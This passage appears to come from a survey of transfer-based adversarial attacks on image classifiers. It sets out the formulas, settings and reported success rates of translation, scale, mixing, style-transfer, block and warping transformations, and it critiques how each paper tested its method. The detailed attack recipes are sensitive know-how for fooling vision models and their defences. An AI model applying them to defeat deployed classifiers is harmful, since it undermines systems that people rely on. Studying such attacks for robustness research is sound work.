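Public code follows the explanation rather than the formula. Torchattacks' implementation of a related attack builds the Gaussian kernel from evenly spaced points between −3σ and 3σ, which gives σ = k/3. The library's version of TI has a kernel function with the same two settings, a length of 15 and a radius of 3. *attacker.py*, an independent implementation on GitHub, spaces its points in the same way. The square root in the paper is probably a slip, but these implementations are by other programmers and can't show which width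 produced the published results.

A researcher who codes the formula as printed, with σ = k/√3, applies a considerably stronger blur than one who uses the library, where σ = k/3. With the library's value, the centre of a 15 by 15 kernel has 2.9% of the total weight, and a wave that repeats every eight pixels along one axis keeps 19% of its amplitude. With the printed value, the centre has 1.1% of the weight and the same wave keeps about 3% of its amplitude.

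To compare the kernels, Dong and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with a budget of 16 and tested the images on eight defences. These were the three networks from ensemble adversarial training, the denoiser trained on classifier outputs, random resizing and padding, JPEG compression, a second image-cleaning method called total variance minimisation, and the third-placed entry in a 2017 defence competition. Averaged over all eight, the success rates in per cent were:

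| Attack | No blur | Uniform | Linear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.8 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 24.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 14.5 | 26.8 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| DI | 19.7 | 29.8 | 40.0 | 41.1 |

Every kernel helps considerably, and the choice matters most when the attack includes DI. Dong and colleagues concluded that larger shifts should have lower weights. They used the Gaussian kernel for the rest of their experiments, including the one in which TI and DI together averaged 82% with four surrogates.

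However, the kernels in this comparison differ in spread as well as shape. At the same length of 15, the uniform kernel has the widest spread, with a standard deviation of 4.3 pixels along each axis, compared with 3.2 for the linear kernel. The uniform kernel may have done worst because it blurs too much. The Gaussian kernel's spread is either well below the linear kernel's or slightly above it, depending on which σ the experiment used.

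A larger perturbation can't explain the 13 points that FGSM gains from the Gaussian kernel, because FGSM already uses almost the full budget at every pixel. In iterative attacks, perturbation size may contribute to the gain, since a blurred gradient could change sign less often between steps and so push pixels further. Dong and colleagues also ran their attacks with a cap on the perturbation's Euclidean length, which removes this advantage. With that cap, TI added 6.4 points to MI-FGSM when the examples were made on Inception-v3, compared with 15.1 under the usual cap. But the Euclidean cap was tighter, allowing a root-mean-square change of 10 per pixel value, which could also explain the smaller gain.

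### How large the kernel should be

Dong and colleagues varied the length of the Gaussian kernel from 1 pixel, which leaves the gradient unchanged, to 21 pixels in steps of two. They again used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and tested on five of the defences. The attack success rate rose with kernel length at first and levelled off beyond 15, so they chose a 15 by 15 kernel.

In this experiment σ is proportional to k, so a longer kernel also has a wider bell curve. Length alone is a poor measure of blur strength. With σ = k/3, a 3 by 3 kernel has 96% of its weight at the centre and hardly blurs the gradient, while with σ = k/√3 the centre has only 48%. Someone who shortens the kernel in a library that fixes the radius at 3σ may therefore disable TI almost completely without noticing.

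For undefended target models, Dong and colleagues used a 7 by 7 kernel instead, reasoning that such models rely on similar regions to the surrogate. But an attacker may not know whether the target is defended.

Later papers sometimes use one kernel size for all target models. Zhou and colleagues used the 7 by 7 kernel throughout their comparison, even for adversarially trained models, and described their settings as the defaults from the original papers. The original setting for defended models was 15 by 15, so their comparison probably understates how well TI works against those models. TI still did better than DI on the adversarially trained models, but worse on the undefended ones.

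### What the blur does to the picture

Ordinary adversarial perturbations look like fine-grained noise. TI makes them smoother and coarser, and in example images from Dong and colleagues, the grain grows as the kernel length increases from 1 to 15.

Coarser patterns are easier to see. Sharma and colleagues judged unrestricted perturbations imperceptible even at a budget of 32, but found low-frequency ones perceptible at 16. The budget doesn't reflect how neighbouring changes combine, so two attacks with the same budget can differ noticeably in visibility. When TI beats an unblurred attack at a budget of 16, it also makes a more visible change, which the success rate doesn't measure.

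*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) describes an attempt to make the texture that TI leaves less visible. This texture is most noticeable in smooth parts of a picture, where the brightness barely changes from one pixel to the next, so the attack measures the local roughness of the image and varies the kernel accordingly. In rough areas, which hide texture well, the kernel approaches the uniform one.

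According to a footnote in that paper, the adapted operation is, strictly speaking, no longer translation-invariant and keeps the name only because of its origin. A kernel that changes across the image doesn't correspond to any fixed set of weights on shifted copies, so the original derivation can't justify it. Treating the operation as a low-pass filter with adjustable strength doesn't require that derivation.

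## Darkened copies and mixing in other images

The scale-invariant attack (SI) computes gradients on copies of the image with smaller pixel values. "Scale" refers to pixel intensity, so the copies keep the original width and height, unlike the resized views in DI.

At each step, Lin and colleagues divide the current image by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, compute a gradient on each copy, and average the results:

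$$\bar g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\nabla_{x_t} J\big(f(x_t/2^i),\, y\big), \qquad m = 5.$$

The limits of the sum come from the paper's pseudo-code. The paper's formula for the objective instead runs up to i = m, which would add a sixth copy.

Dividing by two darkens the picture only if zero stands for black. Some implementations store pixel values from −1 to 1, where zero is mid-grey, so the division lowers the contrast instead, but both versions are called SI. On the 0 to 255 scale, if zero is black, a bright pixel of 200 drops to 100 and a dark pixel of 50 drops to 25. If zero is mid-grey, the bright pixel drops only to 164 and the dark pixel rises to 89.

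By the chain rule, dividing a copy by 2^i also divides its gradient by 2^i. If the five gradients were equally large before this division, the undivided copy would contribute 52% of their sum and the darkest copy 3%.

Lin and colleagues published SI together with Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current image. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, Nesterov momentum alone succeeded on 52.6% of images against Inception-v4, and adding SI raised this to 76.0%. Against the first of the networks from ensemble adversarial training, SI raised success from 12.9% to 31.6%.

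### Keeping the loss, changing the gradient

SI is an example of model augmentation, which treats "transform, then classify" as a new surrogate. This requires a loss-preserving transformation T, one for which the surrogate has nearly the same loss on the transformed image as on the original, for any image x:

$$J(f(T(x)), y) \approx J(f(x), y).$$

In SI, the copies at five intensities stand in for five surrogates.

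Lin and colleagues checked that changes of intensity preserve the loss by multiplying 1,000 ImageNet images by factors from 0.1 to 2.0, in steps of 0.1, and averaging the loss of four undefended networks at each factor. The curves were nearly flat from 0.1 to 1.3. That range covers four of SI's five copies, but the fifth has a factor of 1/16 (0.0625), which is below the lowest factor tested.

They don't know why the loss is so stable, but suggest that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, may offset the change in intensity. But in a trained network, batch normalisation normally uses averages stored from training, so it applies the same rescaling to a faint picture as to a bright one, which their explanation doesn't account for.

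Besides a flat loss curve, SI needs the scaled copies to yield different gradients. If halving the pixel values left the loss exactly unchanged for every image, the second copy would yield the same gradient as the first, and averaging the two would change nothing, as with the shifted images behind TI.

SI can work under the definition because the loss only has to stay approximately the same. Two loss functions can have similar values at a given image but different gradients there. A transformation therefore helps only if it roughly preserves the loss and changes the gradient. Lin and colleagues measured the loss and the final success rates, but not how much the five gradients differ.

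The loss on each copy has to stay close to the loss on the original image, because a gradient computed on an unrecognisable picture carries little information about the object. Such copies can also weaken the attack disproportionately, because misclassified copies tend to dominate an average of separate gradients.

### Why ordinary mixup fails

SI, like DI and TI, alters a single picture. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, asked whether other pictures could help, and first tried mixup, a common technique for training classifiers. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion:

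$$\tilde x = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)x', \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y + (1-\lambda) y',$$

where x′ is a randomly chosen image, y′ is its label and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

Mixup did badly as an attack. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it lowered MI-FGSM's success rate on the surrogate from 100% to 71.8%. The success rate rose from 43.6% to 44.2% against Inception-v4 and by about three points against ResNet-101, but fell slightly against Inception-ResNet-v2.

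Wang, He and colleagues argue that mixup treats both images equally, so much of the gradient relates to the added image. For example, an even blend of a dog and a teapot doesn't preserve the loss for "dog".

The second reason is the blended label, which splits the loss in two:

$$\lambda J(f(\tilde x), y) + (1-\lambda) J(f(\tilde x), y').$$

Raising this sum means lowering the surrogate's score for the teapot as well as for the dog. But the final adversarial image contains no teapot, so lowering the teapot's score doesn't help the attacker.

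### Admix

Admix, the method they proposed instead, adds a faint copy of another image and keeps the original label. Each copy has the form

$$\tilde x = \gamma_i\,(x_t + \eta\, x'), \qquad \gamma_i = 1/2^i,$$

with η = 0.2. The picture x′ comes from a different class. At each step the attack draws three such pictures, makes five copies of each mixture at SI's intensities, and averages the gradients:

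$$\bar g = \frac{1}{m_1 m_2}\sum_{x'}\sum_{i=0}^{m_1-1}\nabla_{x_t} J\big(f(\gamma_i(x_t+\eta x')),\, y\big), \qquad m_1=5,\; m_2=3.$$

That makes 15 gradients per step and 150 for a ten-step attack.

Take a pixel with the value 100, on a scale where zero is black, and suppose that the three added pictures have the values 200, 120 and 50 at the same place. The mixtures are

$$100+0.2\times200=140,\quad 100+0.2\times120=124,\quad 100+0.2\times50=110.$$

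The first mixture then yields copies with the values 140, 70, 35, 17.5 and 8.75. With η = 0, all three mixtures equal 100 and each yields 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so Admix reduces to SI with each copy computed three times.

Wang, He and colleagues compared the single transformations on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16. They added each transformation to MI-FGSM and used Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The success rates in per cent were:

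| Attack | Gradients per step | Inception-v4 | ResNet-101 | Inception-v3, ensemble adversarial training, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 13.1 |
| DI | 1 | 64.3 | 53.2 | 19.9 |
| TI | 1 | 48.8 | 39.5 | 24.8 |
| SI | 5 | 69.4 | 62.7 | 32.5 |
| Admix | 15 | 82.6 | 75.2 | 39.0 |

Admix leads SI by about 13 points on the two undefended networks and by 6.5 on the defended one. TI would probably have done better on the defended network with a kernel larger than the 7 by 7 one used in this test.

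SI's lead over DI depends on the surrogate. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate in the same experiment, DI reached 69.5% on Inception-v4 and SI 68.9%. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which uses ResNet-50, DI averaged 49.6% over thirteen models and SI 47.9%, although SI needs five times as many gradients. Admix still did better than both, averaging 56.6%.

Wang, He and colleagues also separately tested Admix's two changes to mixup, keeping the original image dominant and keeping its label. Mixup with the original label did better than ordinary mixup. Admix with blended labels did better than either, and standard Admix did best. Keeping the original image dominant therefore seems to matter more than keeping the label, though both help.

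The Admix paper attributes the remaining gain to mixing in a little of an image from another class, which it argues moves the input closer to the surrogate's decision boundary, where the gradient points more accurately toward an error. The paper tests this by running the same procedure with Cutmix, which replaces a patch of the image with a patch from another and doesn't necessarily move it closer to the boundary. Cutmix did better than SI on undefended networks but worse on adversarially trained ones, and did much worse than Admix on both.

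This shows that content from other classes isn't enough by itself. It is weaker evidence about decision boundaries, because Cutmix also deletes part of the object, and a pasted patch may well move the image toward the other class too. Adding faint pictures of the same class, or noise of the same strength, would have been a more direct test.

### How much of the lead comes from extra gradients

Admix computes three times as many gradients as SI, so the table doesn't compare the two at equal compute. Wang, He and colleagues also tested Admix with different numbers of added pictures. With one added picture, Admix needs five gradients, the same as SI, and it already transferred better to all six other networks, so mixing helps even without extra gradients.

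Adding three pictures instead of one raised success further on every network, though this part of the lead does require more computation. With more than three, success tended to fall on undefended networks but kept rising on adversarially trained ones. The fall is odd, since more random draws only give a more precise estimate of the same average. Perhaps a little randomness in the gradient helps transfer between undefended networks.

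*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) raised SI to 32 copies and Admix to eight intensities per mixture, so that both used as much computation as the paper's own attack. On Inception-v4, SI reached 69.9% and Admix 80.1%. SI with five copies had scored 69.4% in the *Admix* experiment, on a different sample of images, so the 27 additional copies apparently barely helped.

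The copies after the fifth could hardly have added much. The sixth has 1/32 of the original intensity, and the 32nd has about one two-billionth. By the chain rule, each copy's gradient is scaled by the same factor as its intensity, so all the copies after the fifth together have about 3% of the total weight. SI as defined can't make good use of 32 gradients, so this result doesn't show what an attacker could gain by computing them on more varied views.

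Comparing attacks at an equal number of gradients also favors some over others. *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (2023) reports that, among DI, TI, SI and Admix, the attacks that transfer best are those whose altered images least resemble the originals. Such images also give less stable gradients, so these attacks need more copies. A limit of one gradient per step would therefore put Admix at a disadvantage.

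Still, it is fairly easy to compare attacks using the same amount of computation. *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (2022) reports that when Admix and another attack each used 3,000 gradient calculations, the other attack did better on every model. That attack uses integrated gradients, which average the gradients at points along a line between two images. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ask authors to report how much computation their attacks use, since many recent ones do better by evaluating more copies.

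The kind of view can matter more than the number of views. In that benchmark, DEM, which combines five differently sized frames, averaged 68.1%. This is 11.5 points higher than Admix, although DEM's original design uses a third as many views per step.

### Paths toward other colours

Zhang and colleagues noticed that SI's copies all lie on a straight line between the image and a blank picture, in which every pixel is zero:

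$$\frac{x}{2^i} = \frac{1}{2^i}\,x + \Big(1-\frac{1}{2^i}\Big)\cdot 0.$$

Admix follows the same kind of line but starts from the mixture. The path-augmented method (PAM) replaces the single blank picture with several plain colours. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and Zhang and colleagues set each of the red, green and blue channels to −1, 0 or 1. This gives 27 colours, including black, white and the mid-grey used in SI.

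The attack is then built in three stages:

1. Run an attack along each of the 27 paths on 1,000 development images and rank the paths by how well the results transfer.
2. Keep the best eight paths.
3. At each step of the real attack, compute gradients on four copies along each path and average all 32.

The first stage requires other networks to measure transfer on, so an attacker with only one surrogate would have to use someone else's ranking. It also ranks each path individually, without checking whether the best eight work well together.

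PAM has a second component, a small network called the semantics predictor. It is meant to stop each path before the object becomes unrecognisable. For each path it outputs a number r between 0 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues train it to find the point at which the classifier's score for the true label equals its highest score for any other. Their attack formula uses r as follows, with c for the plain colour:

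$$x^{(i)} = \frac{1}{2^i}\,x_t + \Big(1-\frac{1}{2^i}\Big)\, r\, c.$$

As printed, the formula doesn't shorten the path, because the image still fades by the same factor at each copy and r only weakens the colour it fades toward. On SI's path, c is zero, so r has no effect. Yet the paper reports that adding the predictor to SI improves it, so the experiments presumably used a different formula. The predictor's training uses the blend r·c + (1 − r)·x, which does stop partway along the path.

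The ablation, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, gave these success rates in per cent:

| Attack | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 | Inception-v3, ensemble adversarial training, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 67.7 | 63.2 | 31.4 |
| SI + predictor | 68.3 | 64.3 | 32.5 |
| SI + more paths | 79.7 | 76.4 | 40.7 |
| PAM (both) | 81.2 | 77.5 | 43.4 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the additional colours. Even using only the best of the 27 paths beat SI by more than a point on average, with the same amount of computation. The comparison somewhat favours the eight paths, because SI had to compute its 32 gradients on nearly blank copies.

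On Inception-v4, PAM reached 83.7%, 3.6 points more than Admix. In the 2026 benchmark, PAM averaged 55.8%, slightly below Admix's 56.6%. PAM led by 5.6 points on Inception-v3 but trailed on all four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Zhang and colleagues had tested only convolutional networks and defences.

### Even spacing and mix masks

Where Zhang and colleagues added new paths, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Boost Adversarial Transferability by Uniform Scale and Mix Mask Method*, kept the path to black and moved the points along it. In their tests, SI's average success fell when it used more than five copies, because the later copies were almost black. Their method, US-MM, spaces the intensities evenly between a lower limit L and an upper limit H:

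$$s_i = L + i\,\frac{H-L}{m-1}, \qquad i = 0,\dots,m-1.$$

With L = 0.1, H = 0.75 and five copies, the factors are 0.1, 0.2625, 0.425, 0.5875 and 0.75, so no copy has the original intensity. Setting H to 1, which includes the original intensity, lowered the success rate, and Wang, Ying and colleagues suspect overfitting. Similarly, DI transferred best from ordinary ImageNet surrogates when it used no gradient from the untransformed image.

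Up to five copies, even spacing and SI performed about equally well. With more copies, SI declined and even spacing kept improving.

The decline doesn't fit well with the 69.9% that Zhang and colleagues measured for SI with 32 copies. The way the code computes gradients may explain the decline. The pseudo-code for US-MM takes each gradient with respect to the altered copy instead of the current image. This leaves out the chain-rule factor, so a nearly black copy would count as much as any other. If the SI code in these tests did the same, extra copies would noticeably weaken the attack.

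The second part of US-MM changes how the other image is mixed in. Wang, Ying and colleagues object that Admix can overwhelm dark parts of the original and that it only ever makes pixels brighter. The second objection holds only when zero represents black. When pixel values range from −1 to 1, dark pixels are negative, so adding them darkens the result.

Their alternative turns the other picture into a mask and multiplies the image by it, pixel by pixel:

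$$M = (1-r) + 2r\,x', \qquad \tilde x = M \odot x.$$

Here pixel values run from 0 to 1, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the mask strength r is 0.5. Every entry of M then lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so no pixel can change by more than half its value.

Some pixels on the 0 to 255 scale show the difference:

| Original pixel | Pixel in the other picture | After Admix's addition | After the mask |
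|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 140 | 128 |
| 100 | 50 | 110 | 70 |
| 20 | 200 | 60 | 26 |

Addition triples the dark pixel in the last row, while the mask raises it by less than a third.

To isolate the mask's effect, Wang, Ying and colleagues combined it with SI's original intensities and compared this combination with Admix, using 15 gradients per step for both. The combination did much better on all five target models. Success rose quickly as r went from 0 to 0.5 and dropped slightly beyond that, perhaps because stronger masks begin to damage the object.

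The full method, also with 15 gradients, reached a 92.8% success rate from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, compared with 81.6% for Admix and 67.3% for SI. It uses five intensities, and even spacing had shown no clear advantage over SI at that number, so the mask probably accounts for most of the gain.

The results call for some caution because Wang, Ying and colleagues chose L, H and r by testing on the same five networks that appear in the main results. Their DI baseline also reached only 39.1% on Inception-v4, compared with 64.3% in the *Admix* paper, so the margin over DI in their table is weak evidence that US-MM outperforms DI. The margin over Admix has held up better, with US-MM averaging 63.9% in the 2026 benchmark, 7.3 points more than Admix.

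Other methods mix in only the high-frequency detail of another picture, or mix features inside the surrogate for targeted attacks.

### Repainting the image

The style transfer method (STM) changes an image far more than any mask does. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) observe that a classifier trained on one kind of picture often does badly on another. They suggest that differences between networks limit transfer in a similar way, and that an attacker should therefore use images of several kinds. They make these images with a style transfer network, which changes a photo's textures, colours and contrast but leaves its content recognisable to people.

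One step of the attack runs as follows:

1. Draw a random vector that specifies a style, and repaint the current adversarial image in that style.
2. Blend the result half and half with the original image.
3. Add random noise of up to twice the budget to each pixel value.
4. Compute the gradient on the result.
5. Repeat with new styles and noise until there are 20 gradients, and use their average in the momentum rule.

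The pseudo-code uses the clean photo for the original image's half of the blend, so the perturbation enters only through the repainted half. It takes the gradient with respect to the blended picture, which saves computation because the attack never has to backpropagate through the style network. The attack then applies this gradient to the image as if blending and repainting had not changed the pixels.

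Classifiers often fail to recognise a repainted dog that people may still recognise. Ge and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the style network so that four classifiers would label its output correctly. They then measured accuracy on the repainted images, averaged over six undefended networks, and compared it with transfer from Inception-v3. The attacks in all four rows add noise, and the figures are percentages.

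| Views used in the attack | Accuracy on these views | Success on Inception-v4 | Success on Inception-v3, ensemble adversarial training, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 91.5 | 49.7 | 22.3 |
| Repainted | 30.5 | 57.8 | 36.5 |
| Repainted after fine-tuning | 50.6 | 71.9 | 46.4 |
| The same, blended with the original | 81.6 | 90.8 | 68.3 |

These results are the clearest evidence in this group of papers that a useful transformation should keep the image recognisable and add variety. Among the three repainted versions, transfer rises with the share of views that classifiers still recognise. But classifiers recognise the original image most often, and it gives the worst transfer, so recognisable views aren't enough if they add little variety. Repainting helps somewhat even when the networks misclassify most of the repainted images.

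The table has no row for blending without fine-tuning, which would be the most useful row for an attacker with a single surrogate. Fine-tuning used Inception-v3, Inception-v4, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. Inception-v4 and ResNet-101 are also target models in the main comparison, so STM had some indirect access to networks it was supposed to attack unseen.

That access can't explain the whole result, because the gap was larger on Inception-ResNet-v2, which wasn't used in fine-tuning, than on Inception-v4. STM reached 90.1% on Inception-ResNet-v2 and Admix 75.1%. STM also averaged 73.0% in the 2026 benchmark, the highest of the methods in this section. Its advantage there was especially large against diffusion purification, where it succeeded on 43.6% of images and Admix on 20.7%.

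## Transforming parts of the image separately, and warping it

DI, SI and style transfer each apply one change to the whole image. For example, SI darkens a dog's head and tail by the same factor. The structure invariant attack (SIA), from 2023, cuts the image into blocks and changes each one independently. Later methods shuffle the blocks, bend the image like a rubber sheet, or tilt it as if the camera had moved.

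### A separate operation for each block

One step of SIA runs as follows:

1. Cut the current image at random places into a grid of 3 by 3 blocks.
2. For each block, draw one of ten operations and apply it to that block alone.
3. Make 20 such copies, average their gradients, and use the average in the momentum rule.

Five of the operations only move pixels within the block, by shifting them vertically or horizontally (pixels that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite one), flipping the block along either axis, or rotating it by 180 degrees. The other five change pixel values, by multiplying the block by a random factor between 0 and 1, adding random noise, shrinking the block and enlarging it again, removing the highest 40% of its frequencies, or setting 10% of its pixels to zero. Nine blocks with ten options each allow a billion combinations, and a ten-step attack uses 200 copies of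 the image, so it tries at most 200 of them.

The "structure" in SIA's name is the arrangement of the image's blocks. *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* defines it as the relative positions of the block centres, and argues that people rely on it to recognise things, for example by expecting a dog's body to be between its head and its tail. SIA may turn the head upside down, but it keeps it in the same place.

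With a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, SIA succeeded on an average of 92.1% of images across seven other networks, compared with 59.7% for MI-FGSM. Removing any one of the ten operations lowered the success rate by 1.4 to 3.8 points, so no single operation accounts for the gain.

Cutting the image into blocks helps. Success rose as the grid went from a single block, where each copy undergoes one operation throughout, to 3 by 3, and fell slightly with finer grids. In the SIA paper, SIA also did better than a version that applies nine random operations to the whole image. That comparison isolates the effect of the blocks less well, because nine operations in a row can darken, blur and disturb the same pixels repeatedly, whereas SIA alters each pixel only once.

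SIA is based on the idea that more varied copies of an image improve transfer as long as the object stays recognizable. The paper supports this with LPIPS, a distance based on how differently a network's inner layers respond to two images. The average distance from the original image was 0.43 for DI, 0.48 for SI and 0.73 for Admix. But a frequency-based attack in the same comparison had a distance of only 0.34, and it transferred better than the other existing attacks in most of the paper's tests. LPIPS also measures how far each copy is from the original, not how much the copies differ from one another, so a set of identical, badly damaged copies would have a large distance but no variety.

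### Shuffled and rotated blocks

Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) changes the arrangement of the blocks, which SIA preserves. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) cut the image into a 2 by 2 grid of blocks, shuffle them, and rotate each by a random angle of up to 24 degrees in either direction. They fill the gaps with zeros and average the gradients of 20 transformed copies.

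Four blocks can appear in 24 orders, including the original. A square block rotated by 24 degrees within its own frame still keeps 86% of its area. Inception-v3 still classified about 86.8% of the transformed images correctly, so this classifier depends less on the arrangement of parts than one would expect from the argument for SIA.

Wang and colleagues justify BSR with heat maps of the regions a classifier relies on, as Dong and colleagues did for TI. They observed that the same adversarial image produces different heat maps on the surrogate and target models, and suspected that this limits transfer. An attacker with several surrogates could average gradients from models that rely on different regions. Shuffling provides similar variety with only one surrogate, because the heat map of a shuffled image differs from the original map even after its blocks are moved back into place. A perturbation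 that works on all the shuffled copies can't depend on a single region, so it should also affect models that rely on other regions.

The direct evidence for this is heat maps for a few example photos. BSR's maps look more alike on Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 than those of other attacks, but Wang and colleagues give no measure of similarity over their 1,000 test images. Similar maps could also result from successful transfer, since two networks that make the same mistake may well base it on the same region. Shuffling alone and rotation alone each improved on MI-FGSM, and the combination did best, but that would also happen if BSR reduced overfitting in any other way.

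Transfer was worst with a single block, where BSR only rotates the whole image, and declined with grids finer than 3 by 3. Transfer rose as the maximum rotation angle increased to 24 degrees and fell beyond that.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, BSR succeeded on 96.2% of images against Inception-v4, 94.7% against Inception-ResNet-v2 and 90.5% against ResNet-101. Admix reached 82.2%, 81.1% and 73.8% against the same three models. PAM reached 76.4% against Inception-v4, but Wang and colleagues ran it with three colour paths instead of the usual eight.

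BSR's lead on defended models varies a lot with the surrogate. It beat Admix by an average of 13 points on the three networks from ensemble adversarial training with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, but by only 1.5 with Inception-v4.

### Bending the image

Cutting an image into blocks leaves straight seams that ordinary photos don't have. A smooth warp changes shapes locally without leaving seams. The deformation-constrained warping attack (DeCoWA), from 2024, uses such a warp to improve transfer from convolutional networks to vision transformers.

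In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping*, Lin, Luo and colleagues first compared how damaged images affect a ResNet-50 and a transformer. Blurring some patches hurt the ResNet-50 more than the transformer. When they filled the image with copies of one small patch, leaving only local detail, the ResNet-50 did better than the transformer. They concluded that convolutional networks overfit to local patterns, and looked for a transformation that varies these patterns but keeps the overall object intact.

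DeCoWA places nine control points on the image and moves each by a small random offset. A thin-plate spline, a formula modelled on the bending of a thin metal sheet, extends the nine movements smoothly to all the other pixels.

A random warp can distort the object too much, so the attack corrects the offsets before it uses them. Write ξ for the offsets and T with subscript ξ for the resulting warp. The correction is one gradient step that lowers the surrogate's loss:

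$$\hat\xi = \xi - \beta\, \nabla_{\xi} J\big(f(T_{\xi}(x_t)),\, y\big), \qquad \beta = 0.02.$$

The attack then computes the image gradient on the corrected copy, which the surrogate recognises more easily. Together, the two steps approximate

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \min_{\xi}\; J\big(f(T_{\xi}(x+\delta)),\, y\big).$$

DeCoWA averages 15 copies per step. Each copy needs one gradient for the warp and another for the image, so a step takes about 30 gradient computations.

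The correction doesn't necessarily protect the object, however. After the first step, the image already carries a perturbation, so a warp can lower the loss either by making the dog easier to recognise or by distorting the perturbation. In the second case, the attack is optimised on the warps that its perturbation withstands worst. That could also help transfer, though it isn't the reason Lin and colleagues give.

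The figures here are the accuracy that remains after an attack, so lower is better for the attacker. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, DeCoWA reduced the average accuracy of eight vision transformers from 93.7% to 22.0%. Admix reduced it to 36.2%, and a frequency-based attack with 15 copies per step to 28.8%. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the transformers' average accuracy was 34.0% under DeCoWA and 48.6% under the frequency-based attack.

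### Changing the viewpoint

The perspective-invariant attack, from August 2026, returns to changing the image as a whole. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, use projective transformations, which describe how a flat picture looks to a camera at an angle. Straight lines stay straight, but parallel lines may converge. A pixel at position (u, v) moves to (u′, v′), where

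$$w = 1 + a_7 u + a_8 v, \qquad u' = \frac{a_1 u + a_2 v + a_3}{w}, \qquad v' = \frac{a_4 u + a_5 v + a_6}{w}.$$

The eight numbers a₁ to a₈ determine the transformation. Choosing where the four corners go is enough to find them, because each corner's two coordinates give two equations. The attack moves each corner by up to 30% of the image's side along each axis, which is 89 pixels for a 299-pixel image. It then solves the equations, redraws the image and crops whatever falls outside the frame.

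Each step averages over 20 copies. On average, all four corners move freely in 40% of the copies, form a parallelogram in 30% and form a rectangle in 20%. In the remaining 10%, the whole picture shifts. Liang and colleagues add these simpler cases because four independently drawn corners form an exact parallelogram only about once in 72,000 draws. This is a weak argument, since a near-parallelogram has almost the same effect, but the mixture worked better in practice.

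They tested the ingredients with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The averages below cover eight undefended networks, including the surrogate, on which every version scored 100%:

| Movement of the corners | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole picture shifts | 73.6 |
| Corners form a rectangle | 75.2 |
| Corners form a parallelogram | 76.9 |
| Four free corners | 80.7 |
| Mixture of all four | 82.9 |

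Setting a₇ and a₈, the two numbers that produce perspective, to zero lowered the result for free corners from 80.7% to 77.0%, so perspective contributes.

TI blurs the gradient to imitate shifted images. In the same set-up, it averaged 55.3%, 18 points less than plain shifts of the image itself. This gap can't be attributed to the approximation alone, because the real shifts were as large as 89 pixels and used 20 gradients per step, whereas TI uses one gradient and even a 15 by 15 kernel covers shifts of at most seven pixels. Still, the gap shows how much an attacker with enough computing time can gain by actually moving the image.

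The main comparison used a budget of 16 and ran each competing attack with the settings from its own paper. All target models except Inception-v3 are vision transformers or closely related models. The success rates below are percentages, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Copies per step | Inception-v3 | ViT | LeViT | ConViT | PiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 76.1 | 29.7 | 32.4 | 19.8 | 29.8 |
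| SIA | 20 | 96.2 | 45.6 | 68.9 | 39.0 | 59.0 |
| BSR | 20 | 95.5 | 48.8 | 71.6 | 40.6 | 60.7 |
| DeCoWA | 15 | 95.9 | 53.3 | 68.6 | 41.1 | 59.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 20 | 97.9 | 58.1 | 82.1 | 52.8 | 67.4 |
| Perspective-invariant | 20 | 98.1 | 60.0 | 81.9 | 54.3 | 69.3 |

On the transformers, the perspective-invariant attack is 7 to 13 points ahead of the best of SIA, BSR and DeCoWA. It leads the method of Zhou and colleagues, which shrinks the image and moves it around the frame, by at most 2 points, and is slightly behind it on LeViT. Averaged over all eight networks, this lead is between 0.1 and 1.0 points for each of the four surrogates. Liang and colleagues chose the corner range and the mixture by testing on the same eight networks, which could account for a lead that small. The attack has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 0.74 seconds per image compared with 1.22.

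A method without any perspective tilt comes this close, so tilt can't be essential for good transfer. Large movements of the whole image, which both methods use, may matter more.

Absolute success rates are hard to compare across papers, as the results for DeCoWA show. Lin and colleagues used it to reduce ConViT's accuracy to 30.3%, an error rate of 69.7%, while Liang and colleagues measured a success rate of 41.1% with the same type of surrogate and the same budget. DI shows a similar gap, with an error rate of 41.2% in one paper and 19.8% in the other. The later set-up seems harder for every attack, perhaps because the two papers use networks with different sizes and trained weights.

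### How much change the object can take

All these methods transfer worse beyond a certain strength. The perspective-invariant attack had an average success rate of 76.2% when corners could move by 5% of the image's side, 82.9% at 30%, and 78.1% at 45%. BSR did best at 24 degrees, and SIA with nine blocks.

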